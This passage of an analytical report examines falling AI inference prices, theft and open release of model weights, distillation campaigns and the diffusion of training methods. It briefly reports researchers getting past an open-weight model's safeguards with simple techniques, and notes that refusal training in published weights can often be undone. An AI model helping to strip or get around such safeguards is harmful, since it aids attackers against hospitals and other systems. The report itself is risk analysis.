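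In practice the gain is usually smaller, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The user must also be able to recognise a success. An attempt to break into a test computer clearly succeeds or fails within minutes, while a biological design may need weeks of laboratory testing. Teams of agents can take on jobs too large for one agent, but Epoch AI warned in a July 2026 report that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results.

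Training determines how much this extra spending can achieve. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Toby Ord, agrees with him that when a model can solve a task by using more inference compute, this is often more efficient than further reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks they couldn't have done before with any amount of inference, largely because it teaches them to use long outputs well.

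Some evidence suggests that these gains are large. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four measures of capability improved faster after the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Developers scaled up inference and reinforcement learning in the same few months, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning exercises called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, so this result would fit the idea that much of the recent progress depends on heavy use of inference compute. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data to compare.

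Inference is a separate barrier from training, which the developer pays for only once. Users pay each time they run the model, even if they got the weights for free. A safety test with a $100 budget may also miss what the same model can do with $100,000 of compute.

### How fast the price falls

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured what they call the price of thought, the lowest cost per question of reaching a given benchmark score. They tracked it over about three years on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The measure includes the cost of the extra tokens that reasoning models use. In January 2025, a new OpenAI model could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04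 cents a question.

On average, prices fell by 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, which is much slower than in that example. They fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. The fall also slows with time after a model first reaches a given score, from about 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors arrive.

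Better chips explain little of the fall in price. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the computing power that a dollar buys rose about 2.5-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, or roughly 1.4-fold a year. The remaining factor of about nine a year comes from smaller models, better software and lower profit margins. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, a post on LessWrong, points out that price cuts caused by competition stop once prices are close to cost, while technical progress can continue. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, adds that AI companies are losing money, so investors may be paying for part of the fall. Both are good reasons not to assume that prices will keep falling 13-fold a year for many years, but a buyer benefits from a subsidised price as much as from a real improvement.

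Other researchers find much slower price declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and adjusted them for quality using benchmark scores. The price per token at constant quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 2.1-fold. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. *The Price of Progress* (2025) likewise found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen.

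These results probably don't contradict the 13-fold figure. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches an old score, while Zhu's price per task reflects buyers moving to models that reason for longer. Last year's ability now costs much less, while always using the best model costs about the same as before. Zhu's result is also sensitive to the choice of tests. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models, but it moved the yearly rate by 0.49 log points. If leaked questions distort one index that much, they may distort others too.

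### The price of one dangerous result

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, gives an unusually clear price for a single hard result. It reports that Anthropic's model found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, in 60 hours and for about $100,000 in usage costs. Digital signatures prove who wrote a message or released a piece of software, so a similar attack on a widely used scheme could be very harmful. The cost averages about $1,700 an hour, enough to run about 220 agents at once at the Opus 4.7 price.

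Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. This was much cheaper than the HAWK result, but the two prices don't show a trend because the tasks differ in difficulty. GLM 5.3 worked backwards from repairs that the Firefox developers had already made but that hadn't yet reached users, while the model in the HAWK case had to find the weakness itself.

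If the cost falls 13-fold a year, the $100,000 becomes about $7,700 after one year and $590 after two. *The Price of Progress* cites this rate for AIME, a school mathematics competition. The table compares it with the other measured rates.

| Assumed fall in price | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year | $7,700 | $590 | $46 |
| 75-fold a year at first, slowing steadily to 4.7-fold after two years | $2,700 | $280 | $60 |
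| 7-fold a year, the low end for games | $14,000 | $2,000 | $290 |
| 3.2-fold a year, measured on AIME | $31,000 | $9,600 | $3,000 |
| 2.1-fold a year, Zhu's price per token | $48,000 | $23,000 | $11,000 |

All these projections assume that a rate measured on benchmarks also holds for much harder tasks. Benchmark questions are short and have known answers, whereas the HAWK attack took days and nobody knew beforehand whether an attack existed. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* looks at a harder benchmark, the Aider Polyglot programming exercises, and reports a halving time of 1.0 to 2.4 months, depending on how the line is fitted. That is equivalent to a fall in cost of between 31-fold and 3,000-fold a year. So wide a range is a poor basis for a forecast, but even its slow end is faster than 13-fold, so there is no sign here that harder questions get cheaper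 more slowly.

Evidence from open-ended work conflicts with this. None of the models met Epoch AI's standard on its real tasks, so there is no price for that level of performance that could fall. The acceleration since 2024 is also concentrated in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can therefore train heavily. The type of task seems to matter more than its difficulty. An attack on a signature scheme is a mathematical result that others can check, so the faster rates are more plausible for it than for running a long fraud or planning laboratory work. If the true rate for such results lies between the AIME figure and the average across all five benchmarks, a result of HAWK's difficulty would cost between about $600 and $10,000 by mid-2028.

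A single success is still a weak basis for estimating the price. If only one in five such projects finds anything, the expected cost of a success today is $500,000. Projects are also likely to find weaknesses in the easiest targets first, which would make each later discovery harder. Finally, the projections apply only once competing models can find such weaknesses at all.

### Will inference stay scarce?

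Ord worries that inference is a lasting burden because users have to pay for it every time. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls so fast that the burden may not last long. This reply is convincing for a fixed task. Even at the AIME rate, a task that costs $100,000 would cost $3,000 within three years, and at the average rate an individual could pay for it within two.

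The opposing view is that people will always find more expensive uses for AI. Li and Bye report that leading developers' revenues have recently grown about fivefold a year, while the price of any fixed ability fell much faster. Customers have evidently spent the savings on stronger models and more use. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was between 200 million and 4 billion a second and growing about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens hardware could supply for a model of fixed size grew only 3.4-fold. If demand were a tenth of supply, it would catch up in about two years at those rates.

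Supply has since grown faster than that by one measure. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The larger figure comes from an index, described in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), that includes memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. This index suits agents better because reading long contexts depends heavily on memory. If supply grew 4.6-fold a year, demand that started at a tenth of supply would take three years to catch up instead of two. A government that counts only operations will underestimate how much a rival's capacity to run agents has grown.

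Even so, demand is growing faster than either measure of supply. A shortage would probably raise prices for the strongest models and move most users to smaller ones. Epoch AI expects smaller models to match today's strongest ones quickly, so a shortage would do little to restrict access to older capabilities. Scarcity is likely to last for people who need the newest model or very many copies, but it is disappearing for people who need one result at a fixed level of difficulty.

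### One success or sustained scale

Some harms require a model to succeed only once. Someone with a working attack on a widely used program can reuse it against every computer that hasn't installed the fix, with little further help from a model. The same is true of a method for forging signatures or a working recipe for a pathogen. For these harms the relevant figure is the cost per finished task, which the attacker has to pay only once. A criminal gang or a small state can already pay $100,000, and almost anyone can pay $600. A provider that hosts the model also has only a few days to notice something wrong.

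Other harms depend on doing something continuously, so the number of agents matters. Examples are talking to millions of people to defraud or persuade them, reading an entire population's messages, breaking into thousands of organisations at once, and automating AI research. At the first table's cost for long contexts, running 10,000 agents for a year would take about 2,400 chips and $85 million. If the work needs only a fixed level of ability and the price falls 13-fold a year, the same operation would cost $6.5 million a year later and $500,000 the year after. Most individuals still could not afford that, and a cloud provider or government is much more likely to notice thousands of chips running all year.

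The price of using a capable enough model will fall much more slowly where better defences keep raising the ability that attackers need. Fraudsters and hackers then need the newest models, whose price per task has hardly fallen. The same is true of automated AI research, because a developer trying to stay ahead competes with companies that run the latest models in huge numbers. Inference compute could well be the limiting input for a country in that position. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A Chinese developer with equally good weights would therefore have far fewer chips to run them on than its American rivals, unless it could rent chips abroad.

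## Model weights: copying, release and distillation

A developer that can't afford to train a strong model can steal an existing model's weights, download published weights, train its own model on a stronger model's answers, or pay the owner for access. Stealing or downloading the weights gives the developer a copy on its own machines, which it can use in ways that no paying customer can.

### What possession adds and what it leaves out

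The owner of a hosted model can watch for misuse, refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that developers permanently lose these options once they publish the weights, because anyone can run a copy on private machines. The published weights still include the effects of refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo it easily.

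A holder can also train the model further for a narrow purpose, and much of this is harmless. AISI points out that open weights let organisations keep their data private, rely on a model that no provider can change, and do safety research that requires access to the model's internals.

Someone who has a model's weights still needs chips to run it. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so a holder needs about eight Nvidia Blackwell chips just to load them. The holder also needs software that divides the model among the chips, and tools that let the model work as an agent, for example by running programs and reading files. Free software provides most of this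 for published models. A thief who took only the weights would also have to work out the model's architecture, which might be hard if the design were unusual.

Someone who has a model's weights can make small improvements to it, but still needs data, methods, staff and training compute to build the next generation. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

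### Theft

Stealing a copy of a model's weights leaves the original in place, unlike stealing fissile material, so the owner may never notice. The standard work on preventing such theft is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They identified 38 ways attackers could steal weights and estimated which kinds of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states, could carry out each one. They then defined five levels of security to match. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, describes the recommendations for each level as preliminary in a summary also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*.

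Developers still fall well short of the top of that scale. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who put both companies at or just below level 3. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop skilled government hackers. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes both as below level 3, which would make even their protection against criminals doubtful.

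Unnamed sources are weak evidence for the exact level, but the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* also places leading companies at roughly level 3. It describes how unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access in April 2026, on the day the company launched it. They used the model, which is less serious than copying its weights, but a company that can't fully control who uses a restricted model still needs better security.

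The attackers most able to steal weights are also the best placed to use them. A state that can defeat level 3 security usually has data centres, engineers and a reason to keep the theft secret. A criminal gang has much less of all three, and usually finds it easier to download an open model than to steal one.

### Open release and the lag behind the frontier

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) is the latest measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, and measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight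 model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The highest-scoring model overall, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The 93-day lag includes the 29 days after Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The lag was 64 days on that date and will keep growing until somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

Epoch AI used a different method and found a longer lag. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This rule is lenient, because it counts an open model as level if it came out ahead in as few as 5 per cent of repeated resamplings of the test scores. When the researchers required the open model to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026,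 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Kimi was still behind Gemini under the strict rule, but their margins of error overlap so much that the two may have been equal.

Other tests show even longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* found, across 17 benchmarks, that open models lagged by four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private. Epoch AI also reports that open models do worse on private questions, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for public tests. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the US frontier in April 2026.

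Testers have measured hacking ability better than any other dangerous capability. AISI tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks and found it level with the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Open-weight models had lagged closed ones by six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind, so the gap may have stopped narrowing.

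A lag of four to seven months is therefore a reasonable working estimate for hacking, and the 93-day figure probably understates how far open-weight models lag in general. Both figures exclude unreleased closed models.

Once an open-weight model has a dangerous capability, its developer's safeguards offer little protection. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's maker, Z.ai, but AISI's testers also found that safeguards barely slowed them on the open-weight models they tried.

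Supporters of open release reply that defenders get the same tools. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, objects that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Papadatos has the better argument about hospitals, and the lag is useful mainly if the people who run such places use it to repair their systems.

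### Distillation

A developer that can't get a rival's weights can still copy some of what they do. In the simplest form of distillation, it sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce them. If the stronger model (the teacher) writes an answer of *m* tokens, training adjusts the weaker one (the student) to reduce

loss = −(1/*m*) Σ ln *q*ᵢ

where *q*ᵢ is the probability the student gives to the teacher's *i*th token. This is the loss from pretraining, applied to worked solutions instead of ordinary text. A customer who asks the teacher to continue "I really like" might get back only "chocolate". Somebody with the weights can see that the teacher gave "chocolate" 60 per cent and "music" 30 per cent, and can train the student to match the whole distribution, so each example teaches more.

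The teacher model can also write practice tasks or mark the student model's attempts, and the student then learns by trial and reward. Either way, the student's developer avoids much of the work of working out what good answers look like. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones to sell.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

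| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic thinks it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and marking answers for use in training |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Work as an agent, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, use of tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and believes the developers bought access from resellers. It attributes the campaigns to them with "high confidence", based on IP addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of MiniMax's traffic to that model within 24 hours.

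Sixteen million exchanges would have cost about $800,000 at Claude Opus 4.7's price of $25 per million output tokens, if the answers averaged 2,000 tokens and not counting the questions. A training run of 10^25 operations costs about 17 times as much.

China's government denies that its companies depend on distillation. Its Commerce Ministry was responding to American accusations about Kimi K3, made after the model's release in July, and did not directly address the February post. In CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the spokesperson says the accusations lack evidence and apply a double standard, since many American companies have distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson also argues that Chinese models follow American ones too quickly for copying to explain them. That argument is weak if Anthropic is right about MiniMax, because a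 developer that can switch to distilling a new model within a day can follow closely behind it.

The American government has since taken Anthropic's side. In September the National Security Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the federal cybersecurity agency warned that six China-based firms had run large campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Martindale adds that developers can probably block direct campaigns but will find it harder to stop rivals from buying other people's conversations with a model.

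Outsiders can't tell how much distillation contributed to Chinese progress. Anthropic says that this progress depends on it "in significant part", but Anthropic favours export controls and has a reason to credit American models. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged that model "somewhat distilled" and closer to the frontier in post-training than in pretraining. Distillation would produce that pattern, because it passes on skills such as coding more easily than broad knowledge, but so would a shortage of compute for pretraining.

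Developers can't start distilling a model until they have access to it. A company that releases a new model only to a few trusted customers therefore delays distillers as well as attackers, provided the customers don't resell their access.

### Access without possession

Paying customers can suddenly lose access to a model, as Anthropic's did in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, including Americans. Presumably it couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign.

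The controls lasted 18 days. According to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the commerce secretary wrote to Anthropic on 30 June that the company no longer needed a licence to export the models. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, notes that Fable 5 returned with a restriction under which an older model, Opus 4.8, would handle some routine tasks, including coding and debugging.

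Neither the ban nor the restriction would have affected someone with a copy of the weights. The order would have been useless against an open-weight model, since no company could have switched the model off. But for hosted models, such an order is one of the few controls that a government can impose in a day and later lift. It works best on customers who obey the rules, and the accounts that Anthropic found in February show that others can get access through resellers.

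### What a theft is worth in months

The gain from stealing a model is the time until the thief could have got an equally good one legally. For a group that can't train models, that is the time until somebody publishes comparable weights. Someone who stole Claude Fable 5.1 on its release day would have had a 64-day lead before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out with a similar score. The table shows how this lead depends on the date of the theft, assuming that open-weight models keep catching up at the rates measured so far.

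| When the thief gets the weights | If open models catch up 2 months after release | If they take 6 months | If they take 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months before public release | 5 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| On the day of release | 2 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 2 months after release | None | 4 months | 7 months |

The figure is two months based on the Kimi case, six based on tests of hacking ability and nine based on private benchmarks. A thief who needed a month to get the model running would gain a month less in each case.

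Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on hacking benchmarks when it appeared in April 2026. According to Fasano and colleagues, GLM-5.3 offered similar abilities about five months later. On that evidence, stealing even an unusually strong model would have given a criminal group such abilities less than half a year sooner.

The table could understate the lead. Mozilla notes that Artificial Analysis scores Fable 5 as customers receive it, with a weaker model answering some requests. A thief would get the full model every time, and developers tend to restrict access to the full model for the most dangerous tasks.

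These leads will stay short only if companies keep publishing strong models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If all developers stopped publishing, a group limited to 10^24 operations would have to wait until training needed less compute. For a model that first took 10^26 operations, the wait would be 2.6 years if the compute needed fell sixfold each year. Weight security would then protect a lead of years over such groups, instead of months.

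### How efficiency gains change the value of a copy

Cheaper inference lets a small holder do more with the same weights, though less than the fall in prices implies. Much of the 13-fold yearly fall in the price of a given ability comes from new, smaller models, while the holder of a fixed set of weights gains only from cheaper chips and better software for running it. In AISI's simulated network attack, an attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 cost about $85 at the developer's prices, and one with GLM-5.2, which got equally far, cost an estimated $46, so a thief with a copy of Opus 4.5 would probably have done better to download GLM-5.2 instead.

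If better chips and software together halve the cost of running a fixed model every year, a thief whose stolen model has a four-month lead over public ones gets only about a quarter more work per dollar by the end of that lead. Over three years the gain is eightfold, but by then the model is far behind those that anyone can download. Cheaper inference therefore adds little to the value of a theft, but it greatly increases the number of people who can use weights that are already public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier models from a year earlier or less.

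More efficient training shortens a leading developer's lead. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute is 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Less than six months later, Moonshot published Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2 and took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, an eleventh as much. At that pace, efficiency would improve 170-fold in a year, which is far too fast to be a general rate. But Moonshot had the usual advantages of a developer that is catching up, including, if Anthropic is right, Claude's answers to learn from. Those advantages shorten the time until other developers can match an older model without stealing it.

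Published weights also stay available after better models replace them. An old model becomes less useful for hacking as developers patch software, but one that could guide someone through making a pathogen could do so just as well three years later, at perhaps an eighth of the cost.

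## Algorithmic knowledge: published, secret and rediscovered

A developer who wants to build something better than a copied model has to know the methods behind it. These methods fall into five groups, and companies disclose much more about some than others.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | How open it is |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture (the structure of the network) | The Transformer, the basis of nearly all language models since 2018 | Mostly published, apart from companies' latest variants |
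| Data preparation | Filtering web pages, writing synthetic text | Basic methods published, companies' own datasets secret |
| Training recipes | How to divide compute between a bigger model and more text | Published in outline, exact settings often secret |
| Reinforcement learning methods | Rewarding answers that a program can check | Basic method public since January 2025, practice tasks mostly secret |
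| Systems engineering | Keeping thousands of chips busy on one calculation | Much of the software is free, but running it well takes practice |

Competent researchers could rediscover much of what is secret by running similar experiments. Tacit skill is harder for outsiders to acquire. Data is harder to classify, because a rival may know exactly how a company collects expert-written problems and still have to pay for its own. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, puts the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, at about $1 billion each, most of it apparently from large AI developers.

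### Where past gains came from

The threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues measured in pretraining compounds to about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which ideas produced it. They trained small models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements each saved less than half the compute. Together they made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains.

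They then compared the Transformer with the design it replaced, the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. A Transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. It needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. By extending these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, they arrived at this breakdown:

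| Change | Saving in compute | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The gain in the second row came from correcting a mistake. Kaplan and colleagues had advised in 2020 that developers should spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. In 2022 a DeepMind team used a model called Chinchilla to show that the amount of training text should grow just as fast as the model. Two public ideas therefore account for 88 per cent of the gain that Gundlach's team could explain. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained.

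Ho, whose estimate Gundlach's team was examining, reviewed their work in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He found the argument plausible but the evidence thin, because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, while the conclusion concerns runs about 100,000 times larger. An earlier version of the team's study had put the total above 20,000-fold, partly because it extrapolated further. Ho also thinks better data explains much of the progress. The team could hardly have detected this, because they measured loss, and losses on different datasets aren't comparable.

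Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, avoided that problem by testing what the models could do. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. At 10^19 operations, better data had cut the compute needed 12-fold and better recipes had cut it 3.7-fold. Using the newest of both cut it about 15-fold, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would give.

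They warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to absorb mediocre text. They also argue that many new recipes were valuable mainly for making very large runs possible, by keeping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Their experiment was too small to show this.

Nanochat, a modern copy of GPT-2 by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches the original's performance for $73, against about $43,000 in 2019. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026), who says he has never trained a language model, guesses that the 600-fold saving came from cheaper hardware (6-fold), better learning algorithms (5-fold), engineering (2.5-fold) and better data (8-fold). His split is only a rough check, but like the experiments, it puts the combined gain from published improvements to the learning algorithm itself since the Transformer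 at less than tenfold.

All these studies miss unpublished methods, because outsiders can test only published ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that every leading company regularly finds improvements of its own, often 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold. Ten 1.2-fold improvements would give a 6.2-fold gain if they combined perfectly, but Gundlach's results suggest they wouldn't. Byrnes suspects that such figures also count some progress twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of time its chips spend on useful work drops from 60 to 40 per cent, and its engineers restore it to 60. The company may record this as a 1.5-fold gain in algorithms, although it has only made its new chips work as well as the old ones.

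### Methods that pay off only in large runs

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the run. To see why, write the part of a model's loss that more training can remove as

loss = *a* · *C*^(−*α*)

where *C* is the training compute and *α* is how steeply the loss falls. If a new method has a steeper slope *α′*, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed is

saving = *K* · *C*^(1 − *α*/*α′*)

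where *K* is a constant. When the slopes are equal, the exponent is zero and the method saves the same share of compute in every run. When the new slope is steeper, the saving grows with *C*. Researchers call such a method scale-dependent.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with mixture-of-experts models. These divide parts of the network into many sections and use only a few for each token, so the model can have far more parameters without more computation per token. In his invented example, the method cuts compute 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 operations and 4-fold in a run of 10^25. The formula gives the savings for runs between these sizes.

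| Size of training run | Saving from mixture of experts |
|---|---|
| 10^20 operations | 1.1-fold |
| 10^22 operations | 1.8-fold |
| 10^24 operations | 3.1-fold |
| 10^25 operations | 4-fold |

The true size of the saving is uncertain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a 7-fold saving at 10^22 operations and another that found a 20-fold saving at 10^20. Both studies found that the saving grows with scale, whereas Gundlach's team assumed a constant 2-fold saving.

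A researcher limited to 10^20 operations could easily miss a method like Davidson's, since a 10 per cent gain may disappear once somebody tunes the older method properly. Small experiments seem to have missed important results in practice. The mistake that Chinchilla corrected lasted two years, probably because it did little harm at the sizes people had tested and because finding it took a series of expensive runs. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, a way of saving memory that became important only when models grew. Its inventor tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem.

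Reinforcement learning for reasoning may be a more extreme case. A model learns by trial and reward only if some of its attempts succeed, and a very weak model almost never succeeds. Ho thinks this training would have been wasted on GPT-2. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, has described the opposite problem, with many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". So a developer without a large cluster can read about a method and still not know whether it works.

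### How much compute discovery takes

The historical record suggests that this obstacle is smaller than it sounds. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in two strong open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. A limit of eight H100 chips, or of the total compute used to train GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of them. Nine were faster ways of doing an identical calculation and needed almost no operations, although some needed many chips for a short test.

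The Transformer took little compute to discover, about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed could now repeat that work in little more than a day. The most scale-dependent idea on the list was therefore well within reach of a small laboratory. Its advantage in 2017 was already about 77-fold by Gundlach's estimate, large enough to notice without a huge run. Compute matters more for finding ideas whose early advantage is small.

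Barnett's count understates the compute that research requires, because it leaves out failed experiments, later tests at full scale and everything that closed companies have kept secret. Excluding innovations that needed almost no operations, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 operations, or about $1.4 million at the chip prices used above. Most university groups could not afford that, but most companies could.

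Davidson argues that scale-dependence makes little difference. He is interested in whether AI systems that do AI research could improve themselves rapidly without more chips. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026, and the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match the newer model. The company measures a 3.3-fold gain. If it reran the 2026 methods with only 10^25 operations, and the 2025 methods needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, the gain without extra compute would be 2.5-fold. Davidson reasons that companies compare their methods every few months, so compute has little time to grow between comparisons and can't inflate the measured gains much.

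These numbers are invented too, and Davidson asks companies to publish the real ones. His argument applies to companies that already have large clusters. Josephson, answering an earlier version of the case, points out that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of H100s. Together, the evidence suggests that a shortage of compute slows research a little at a well-funded company and a good deal at an independent group, although the independent group can wait for somebody else to publish.

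### How long secrets last

Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain, writes for the Modern War Institute at West Point that breakthroughs in American laboratories no longer give a lasting military advantage. Researchers move between countries and employers, and they posted nearly 45,000 AI papers on the main preprint server in 2025, up from about 12,500 in 2021. When Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outsiders improved it within weeks. A Google engineer wrote in a memo that also leaked, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI."

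Reasoning models are a better example than the leak, because the outsiders who used the leak started from Meta's finished weights. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used model of this kind. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, but it hid the model's raw reasoning and gave no training recipe. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model of similar ability, with a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

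DeepSeek already knew that the approach worked, and OpenAI had disclosed the main technique. DeepSeek also had a strong model to start from, and outsiders don't know exactly when it began working on reasoning. Ho suspects that distillation may have contributed, although OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning would have made that harder. After the R1 paper was published, other developers no longer had to rediscover the method, and several Chinese companies built on it within months.

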